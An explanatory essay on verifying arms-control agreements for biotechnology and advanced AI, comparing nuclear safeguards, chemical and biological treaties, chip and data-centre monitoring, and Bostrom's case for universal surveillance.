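# Whether biotechnology and advanced AI can be monitored internationally without a surveillance state

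## What monitoring must achieve and whom it watches

International verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. States have verified limits on nuclear weapons for more than fifty years and a ban on chemical weapons since 1997. A ban on biological weapons has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has no comparable treaty, though researchers have drafted several. In both biotechnology and AI, much of the dangerous work looks like ordinary research or business, and some of it may need so little space and equipment that finding it could mean watching a great many people. Scholars disagree on whether states can monitor these two fields without becoming surveillance states.

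Some of that disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. A panel of government experts, in a report published in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), treated verification as collecting information and then judging compliance. Monitoring is the first step, collecting information through inspectors, sensors, records or intelligence services. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, gives everyday examples of verification that people barely notice, such as counting change, checking passengers' tickets and checking tax returns. A technology is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and harmful purposes, as a reactor does when it generates electricity and also produces plutonium. A surveillance state routinely watches the general population's communications, movements or private work without individual suspicion or effective limits. This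 definition excludes a police force that taps one suspect's phone under a warrant and an inspector who counts fuel rods.

### Three treaties and a computation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, commits states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they comply. The agency's safeguards are the inspections and material accounting it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They centre on uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one or the other and both are rare and radioactive. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the work in 2025 involved nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

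Nuclear safeguards have wide but uneven coverage. The IAEA had 190 states under safeguards in 2025, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad on the agency's annual statement. The agency reached some conclusion for 179 of them, but was able to conclude for only 75 that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. In the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the IAEA, safeguards apply only at selected facilities. The agency cannot punish violations itself, but it reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

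The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been in force since 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectorate, the OPCW, has overseen the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members declared. Members must also declare plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit those plants routinely (*Fundamental Provisions*, NACWC, India's national authority for the convention). A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that these inspections can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the accused state has no right to refuse. They also describe the convention's best-known failure, in which Syria, a member, used chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections.

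The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Members submit reports on relevant activities as a confidence-building measure, and the UN circulates them. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while a member, and the world learned of it from defectors. The United States later rejected a proposal for verification because it was concerned about proprietary information.

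For AI, the activity to monitor is the training run, in which a developer makes a large model by performing an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers until its output fits the training data. Training runs use AI chips, specialised processors housed by the thousand in data centres. The Nvidia H100 is a common unit for counting these chips. A run's size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest runs of that year at about 10^25 FLOP. An H100 performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about twelve days at full speed to complete a run of that size, and longer in practice.

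Many treaty proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the rules apply, as a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts such a threshold because the science of AI safety is still too immature to support a rule based on showing directly that a system is safe.

### How good detection has to be

Monitoring achieves little if it discovers a violation only after the weapon exists, so the UN panel recommended detecting violations before they threaten an agreement's core security objectives, while the other parties can still respond. How long they have depends on the technology. By the IAEA's published estimates, a state that already holds plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal would need about 7 to 10 days to turn it into bomb components if everything else was ready, while a state starting from low-enriched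 uranium would need 3 to 12 months. Inspectors therefore have reason to check metal stores far more often than ordinary reactor fuel. For AI, Wasil and colleagues set the deadline at the point where a violator gains a meaningful unauthorised advantage, which is much harder to express in weeks.

Detection also has to be likely, though it need not be certain. Suppose that a fraction f of the items on a long list violate the rules, and an inspector checks k items at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, and all k miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

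1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the items violate the rules and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Three hundred checks work about as well on a million items as on ten thousand, which makes spot checks attractive to an agency with few inspectors. The IAEA plans its sampling with a similar formula, adapted to lists of known length, and commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. Even the lower chances of detection may make a government hesitate if it has a lot to lose from exposure. The agency expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect violations, but concedes that nobody can really quantify deterrence.

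The 95% chance of detection assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see and that violations are reasonably common. If half of the violating items would pass inspection, the chance drops to about 78%. Under the agency's version of the formula, reaching 95% on a list of 10,000 items takes 296 checks if 100 are in violation, but 9,500 if only one is. By the same arithmetic, a 95% chance of finding one person in a country of 50 million through random checks would require examining 47.5 million people.

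False alarms also grow with the number of checks. The agency generally sets the chance of a false alarm at about 1% for each statistical test, to limit the number of discrepancies its staff must investigate. At that rate, one test at each of 1,400 honest facilities would produce about 14 false alarms, which inspectors could follow up. One test on each of 50 million people, with a single culprit among them, would put about 500,000 innocent people under suspicion. Better tests and prior information that narrows the search would help, but random screening of a population is a poor way to find a very rare culprit.

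Sampling also assumes that any violation will occur at a declared site, and this assumption has caused the most trouble in practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, but also only a few attempts at serious violations that could have tested it. The corresponding problem in AI is hidden capacity, meaning chips or facilities that could be used to break an agreement and that its monitors do not know about.

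### Cheating governments and dangerous individuals

Most of this experience concerns governments. A government that signs a treaty accepts duties towards other governments, hands over a list of its sites and has trade and diplomatic standing to lose. It can also use its army, secret services and large budget to hide things. Other states monitor it, directly or through an agency such as the IAEA.

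Small groups and individuals are not parties to treaties, and international inspectors have no general right to inspect them, so their own governments have to monitor them. UN Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep laws, export controls and border controls that prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A committee of the Council follows progress, partly through reports from the states themselves. This arrangement mostly lets other countries check whether a government has the right controls, rather than what happens in a particular laboratory. The UN panel found that some states have serious problems monitoring individuals and private bodies on their territory, even when they are willing to try.

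Monitoring governments and monitoring small groups are different tasks, though people often conflate them, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A satellite may reveal a government's new enrichment plant but be useless against a few people with a rented laboratory. A supplier's identity check may stop those people but is unlikely to stop a government that owns the supplier. Domestic policing is also weaker when the government is the violator. More police powers in the Soviet Union would not have exposed its biological weapons programme, because the police answered to the same leadership as the programme.

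Which task matters more depends on what a violation requires. As long as a violation takes a large plant or tens of thousands of chips, the suspects are governments and big companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the computing needed for dangerous AI capabilities may fall over time, which would increase the number of actors who could break an agreement.

### From declared sites to everyone

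The table lists what monitoring can target, from the things most remote from ordinary life to those most intrusive to monitor.

| Target | What the monitor looks at | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Reactors, chemical plants, large data centres | Operators and their staff |
| Materials and equipment | Plutonium, listed chemicals, AI chips | Makers, shippers and owners |
| Customers | Who orders made-to-order DNA or rents large amounts of computing | Firms and researchers who buy |
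| Specialists | Where people with rare skills work, and on what | Those people, at work and between jobs |
| The whole population | Communications, movements, private work | Everyone |

Proposals for AI treaties rely mostly on the measures at the top of this table. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only two would have computing providers check their customers' identities, and two would monitor researchers' employment. None of the survey's categories amounts to watching the general population, but two proposals include cyber and signals intelligence, which can collect bystanders' communications unless the rules limit it.

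Monitoring objects and sites also gathers some information about people. A chip registry holds the names of owners, and an inspector at a declared site may interview its staff. But these people are monitored because of a particular object or job. Monitoring meets the definition of a surveillance state only when it routinely extends to people with no such connection and has no effective limits. Checking every buyer of synthetic DNA is intrusive for biologists, but most of the population would never encounter it.

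### Privacy, secrecy and sovereignty

The complaint that monitoring is "intrusive" can mean several different things. Baker lists privacy rights, state and commercial secrets, and national sovereignty as separate pressures that shaped negotiations over nuclear monitoring.

Privacy belongs to people. If a monitoring body tracks where AI researchers work, a scientist who leaves a well-known laboratory for an unnamed employer may have to explain the move to an official. She loses some privacy even if her work is harmless and nobody learns what it is.

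Companies and armed forces have secrets to protect, including designs, processes and plans. Gas centrifuge plants that enrich uranium are a long-standing example, because a visitor who sees too much could learn how to build one. The IAEA has a special type of inspection for these plants that gives inspectors short-notice access to the centrifuge halls under terms meant to protect sensitive details of the process. The CWC addresses the same concern in a confidentiality annex, which covers both national-security and business information, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*.

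Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the authority to keep foreign officials out. Iran is the current example. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before those strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% that a bomb needs. In November 2026 the agency said that it could not rule out diversion. Iran said it refused talks on renewed inspections because the American president had threatened further attack, so its objection concerns security as well as sovereignty and has little to do with the privacy of individual Iranians.

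Monitoring can reduce privacy, sovereignty and commercial secrecy, and a remedy for one of these losses may do nothing for another. A government that reads all its residents' messages leaves them no privacy, but it gives up no sovereignty and need not expose trade secrets to foreigners. When foreign inspectors enter a state-owned centrifuge hall, the state gives up some sovereignty and risks exposing some secrets, but people living nearby are watched no more closely than before.

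## What nuclear, biological and AI programmes leave to be seen

An activity's physical footprint is the buildings, materials, equipment, power use and staff by which an outsider could notice it. The larger and more distinctive it is, the more monitors can learn from objects and sites, and the less they need to know about people. Inspectors have the longest experience with nuclear programmes, so nuclear inspection methods are a useful standard for monitoring biological and AI programmes.

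### How safeguards count nuclear material

Getting hold of weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step towards a bomb. Designing and assembling the device is simple by comparison, according to Baker. The IAEA therefore tracks the material, using a measure called the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% and about 42 kg enriched to 60%. Some physicists consider both thresholds too high, since a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

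The process begins with a declaration. The state gives the agency an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets out what the list must contain: the type of material, its quantity, its location, its form (pellets, powder, gas or solution) and any changes since the last report. Inspectors then visit, count and weigh items, and take measurements of their own. From these figures the agency draws up a material balance:

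material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors find 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, and the agency has to judge whether someone took it or the measurements were slightly wrong.

Fuel rods are easy to account for because inspectors can count them. Accounting is much harder in a reprocessing plant, where operators dissolve used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, and some plutonium always sticks to pipes and tanks. A large plant can handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the annual balance could easily be out by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft.

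Seals and cameras make up for part of this weakness. An inspector closes a container or door with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and points a camera at the places where material could leave. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows no unexplained movement, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement instead of repeating it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. These devices intrude little on privacy. A camera above a pond of used fuel records cranes, casks and a few employees who know it is there.

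Environmental sampling can reveal work that a state has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles of dust. Enrichment and reprocessing release such particles, and cleaning rarely removes them all. The results need interpretation. In 2003, samples from Iran contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran replied that the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the agency later found that its evidence largely supported this account.

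The Additional Protocol, introduced in 1997, is a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. It widens what the state must declare to include uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material, and it generally lets inspectors visit at 24 hours' notice. Baker found that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often in states that have adopted the protocol, because asking for access is politically easier there.

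Krawec describes three streams of information: inspections, the state's own reports, and a third that includes public sources and governments' tips about one another. The agency's open-source system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts check the entries by hand, each spending between five minutes and an hour a day. Because the agency compares all three streams, a state with a secret programme has to keep its accounts, buildings and public traces consistent with one another. The system does collect social media posts by people who have no connection with a nuclear site, but the posts are public and the search terms concern nuclear technology.

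### Iraq before 1991 and Iran in 2026

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in place. During the 1980s, Iraq was also building a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors did not enter those buildings because their job was to check declared material. Iraq relied mainly on huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up as inefficient. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi government also began a crash effort to make a bomb from the declared reactor fuel.

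Iraq's nuclear programme employed thousands of people and had several large plants, yet foreign intelligence services missed most of it. When the air war began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, inspectors with exceptional powers from the UN Security Council identified more than twenty. A programme's size evidently makes it easier to detect only if someone is looking for the signs and recognises them. The International Atomic Energy Agency now has environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol because of this failure.

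Enrichment has become harder to detect. Making one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Gaseous diffusion, the main method of the early Cold War, used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit, whereas modern centrifuges use about 50. Spread over a year, 5,000 units need a constant supply of about 1.4 megawatts by diffusion but only about 30 kilowatts by centrifuge, so electricity use is unlikely to reveal a centrifuge plant of that size. Western intelligence services did find a larger plant at Fordow, which Iran had designed to hold about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain. Western governments exposed it in September 2009, days after Iran had finally reported it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and before the plant had enriched any uranium.

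In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency knows what material it is looking for but cannot get to it. The missing stock of about 440 kg of uranium, enriched to 60%, would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with a warning from Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but inspectors have made none since June 2025.

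Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so inspecting it reveals little about the missing uranium stock. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge for a year and a half, and that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

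One Iranian site has never been inspected. Associated Press reports that Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and that inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and has asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential.

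The problem in Iran is different from the one in Iraq. Inspectors had measured Iran's declared uranium until their access ended, so other governments have a precise figure for how much is missing but don't know where it is. Nobody could produce such a figure in biology.

### Why the same accounting fails in biology

A material balance works for plutonium because its quantity changes only when someone adds it, removes it or makes it in a reactor, and inspectors can follow what a reactor does. A living culture grows by itself, and thirty doublings multiply it about a billion times, so a laboratory's January inventory puts no useful limit on what it could hold in February. The laboratory could also destroy all but a tiny sample before an inspection, too little for any search to find, and regrow its stock later, so no weight or volume could serve as biology's significant quantity.

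Chemical weapons inspectors do not have this difficulty, because chemicals do not multiply and a military arsenal takes tonnes of them. A rule that plants must declare listed chemicals above set amounts therefore covers militarily important quantities.

Biological equipment is also weak evidence of a weapons programme. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, and the rest of the building may contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Plutonium in an undeclared building is strong evidence of a violation, but a fermenter there is not, because it may belong to a brewer.

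The Soviet Union exploited this overlap. In the early 1970s, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did make some of these, but it used that work as cover for developing biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, put its staff at about 30,000. American analysts had satellite photographs of some suspicious sites, but a photograph cannot show what an apparent pharmaceutical factory is for. Western governments learned Biopreparat's purpose and scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989.

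Biopreparat and Iraq's nuclear programme were both big, and both stayed largely hidden for years. Once outsiders got in, Iraq could offer no convincing civilian explanation for halls of electromagnets and undeclared enriched uranium. By contrast, the American and British experts who toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts continued to deny it and had a civilian explanation for much of the equipment.

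A fatal accident also left room for doubt. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million people, and killed at least 66. The United States suspected a release from an army laboratory there that was not part of Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit the city. It interviewed survivors and relatives, mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and compared the map with weather records. Most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

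The decisive evidence at Sverdlovsk was where several dozen people had been on one day, which survivors and families volunteered long afterwards. To collect such evidence routinely, a monitoring body would need health and movement records for a whole population. Today, genetic analysis of patients' samples might settle a similar case sooner, if the government handed the samples over. UN inspectors did expose Iraq's biological weapons programme in the 1990s, but they had powers that no treaty gives.

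### Chips and the buildings that hold them

AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on an object that very few organisations can make. Koopmanschap and Barten trace the supply of frontier AI chips to a handful of companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them, and TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the two.

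Because there are so few factories, an inspectorate could record every new chip where it is made and track it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could halt production as a last resort. They also think that nobody could now run a frontier-chip factory in secret, because it would have to be so large and complex. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether Taiwan, TSMC and the chips' buyers would cooperate.

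In some ways chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can count them individually, so measurement errors do not build up as they do in a reprocessing plant. Unlike pathogens, chips also cannot multiply. But a missing chip is harder to find than missing plutonium, because it emits no telltale radiation and leaves no distinctive dust.

The largest gap in the accounts concerns chips that factories have already shipped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has tried to trace them, and Koopmanschap and Barten report the results. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The facilities it located house only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total.

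A determined monitor could find more than 15%, since Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. The ownership figures are a better guide to what someone could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough to fill a hundred secret data centres with 10,000 chips each, although there is no evidence in the figures that anyone has done this.

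A data centre of that size would be hard to hide from satellites. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW around the clock, more than 300 times as much as the centrifuge plant in the calculation above, and almost all of this power turns into heat. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers. A building that small with a row of cooling towers stands out, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

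The 10 MW limit rests on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer's classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed four with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish the smallest detectable facility, and intelligence agencies may do better. The sample also provides little evidence about how well disguised data centres can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they expect the larger size to be difficult to hide. Below 10,000, detection quickly becomes harder.

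Electricity records could help monitors if utilities handed them over. A data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less after hours. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A constant load of 10 MW therefore doesn't prove that a site is an AI facility. But a list of sites with such loads would be short enough for monitors to work through, and it would contain industrial customers rather than households.

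### Telling military from civilian use

Locating a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Nuclear plants posed the same problem. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites a senior American official who observed in 1967 that governments could often locate a nuclear facility on their own, but could rarely tell what went on inside without an inspection. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a dual-use technology shape the agreements states can reach about it.

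Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether both uses share a development path, how a state deploys it, and how quickly the state could convert it. Inspectors have to get closer when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the technology reaches into a country's armed forces and economy. When integration is high, close inspection is riskier for the host, because an inspector who comes to check one thing may learn about many others. Technologies that are highly integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Agreements on them need intrusive inspections, which states consider too dangerous to accept.

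Vaynman and Volpe applied the framework to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They class military and civilian nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, since the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is also niche, with few uses and with facilities separate from other industries. An inspector in a reactor hall learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, and Vaynman and Volpe believe this is why states could accept intrusive safeguards.

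In their view, military uses of biotechnology have always been hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They class the technology as niche until 1953, before the revolution in molecular biology, and as highly integrated since then, which puts it in the dead zone. They regard the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory rather than a counterexample, because its verification problems made it a flawed agreement.

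Chemical technology is an awkward case for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe say that specialised military units handle both chemical and biological weapons, and that both civilian industries are widespread in the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as niche, because of its narrow military role, and modern biotechnology as integrated. Integration alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why chemical plants have inspectors and biological laboratories do not. The fact that biological agents can multiply is at least as good an explanation, and politics also played a part. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada who studies AI and strategy, notes that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention broke down partly over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

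AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe end by predicting that international controls on military AI will fail. They expect that inspectors will be unable to tell military AI systems from civilian ones without examining their inner workings, and that AI will spread so widely that states will refuse such access.

This forecast is about AI software, but the computing hardware behind the largest systems is easier to observe, and Daley places it "uneasily between" missile silos and biology. A big training cluster is an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and chips from a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Outsiders can therefore establish that it exists and roughly how large it is, but to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, they need information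 that the owner has good reasons to protect. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the building is fairly distinguishable, while the work inside it belongs in the dead zone.

A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. In the mid-1960s, the superpowers failed to agree to freeze long-range missiles, largely because Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had become larger, and the United States had stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to these physical differences rather than to better satellites. Governments could try to create a similar difference for AI by requiring owners to keep all advanced chips in registered facilities. An unregistered cluster would then be a violation whatever it was computing. Fermenters and other biological equipment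 are too common for such a rule to work.

### Break-out time and the smallest capable actor

The footprint matters less if a violator can finish before anyone reacts. For nuclear weapons, the IAEA's estimates of the time needed range from days to months, depending on the starting material, and inspectors can plan around them. Biology has no comparable agreed figures, because the time would depend on what a laboratory already had and on the scale of the attack.

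For AI, what can be seen depends on where an agreement sets its compute threshold. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest of these limits in about 28 hours and the highest in a little over three years, while 100,000 H100s would reach the highest in about four months. The owner of a permitted cluster would only have to load different software to start a forbidden run.

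The smallest actor capable of a violation also differs among the three fields. So far only states have built nuclear weapons. In biology, the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, to a single scientist. However, he worked at a government laboratory, and an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove his guilt. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. A lone attacker is therefore possible, but even well-funded groups may lack the necessary skill. In AI, a training run on 10,000 H100s is currently a project for a state or a well-funded company.

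| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | No material that stays scarce, though skill may be | Advanced AI chips |
| Facility size | A centrifuge hall, or a reactor with a reprocessing plant | Anything from a laboratory to a factory | About 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100s |
| Power use | About 30 kilowatts for one significant quantity of uranium a year by modern centrifuge, or 1.4 MW by diffusion | No distinctive load | About 10 MW for 10,000 H100s |
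| Civilian overlap | Same plants, but few industries | Medicine, food, farming and research | Research, business and government |
| Time to break out | 7 to 10 days from metal; 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium | No agreed figure | 28 hours to three years on 10,000 H100s, depending on the threshold |
| Smallest capable actor | A state | A skilled individual for a small attack; a state for an arsenal | A state or a well-funded company |

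## The case that surveillance of everyone may become necessary

Inspectors can monitor dangerous nuclear, chemical and AI programmes because these need reactors, chemical plants and data centres. If one person with common equipment could kill millions, inspectors would have no such site to watch. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a society might then have to watch everybody.

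Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that the materials for a bomb would be so hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough to make one. No government there could have kept the method secret for long, or removed glass and batteries from everyday life. In the optimistic version of his story, states lose many cities but survive by using paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

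### The hypothesis and its four types of danger

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

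The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, capacity for global governance is limited, so states cannot dependably solve coordination problems when their vital security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

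He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by using a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that the enemy cannot answer | Global governance |
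| 2b | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with enforcement at home |
| 0 | Well-meaning people trigger a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create a Type 1 vulnerability, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would fall within a few years.

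Stopping such individuals requires preventive policing, in which police find them while they are still preparing, because the threat of punishment does not deter them and punishment itself comes too late. This does not solve the separate problem of dangerous incentives among states. A government that controls everything inside its borders can still decide to strike first, and Bostrom notes that strong control over populations may have made past wars bloodier. Solving that problem requires a global authority that can make every state obey a ban.

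Some dangers would require both policing within countries and a way to make every country do it. If a single release could kill billions, a country that declined to police its residents would endanger all the others, even if it declined because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. His remedy, applied worldwide, would therefore reduce countries' sovereignty as well as people's privacy.

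Bostrom discusses AI in the paper mainly as a possible source of dangerous incentives. In his example, a developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose the lead to a more reckless rival. Watching the general population would do little to change those incentives. His case for universal surveillance rests on technologies that individuals can use, and biology is his leading example.

### A sensor around every neck

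Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance could look like. Everyone wears a device around the neck that he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". It has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officers for abuse.

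Bostrom calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. He assumes this future price rather than estimating it from the cost of cameras, storage and staff. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. That was under 1% of world GDP at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries, and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. Either way, money would not be the main obstacle.

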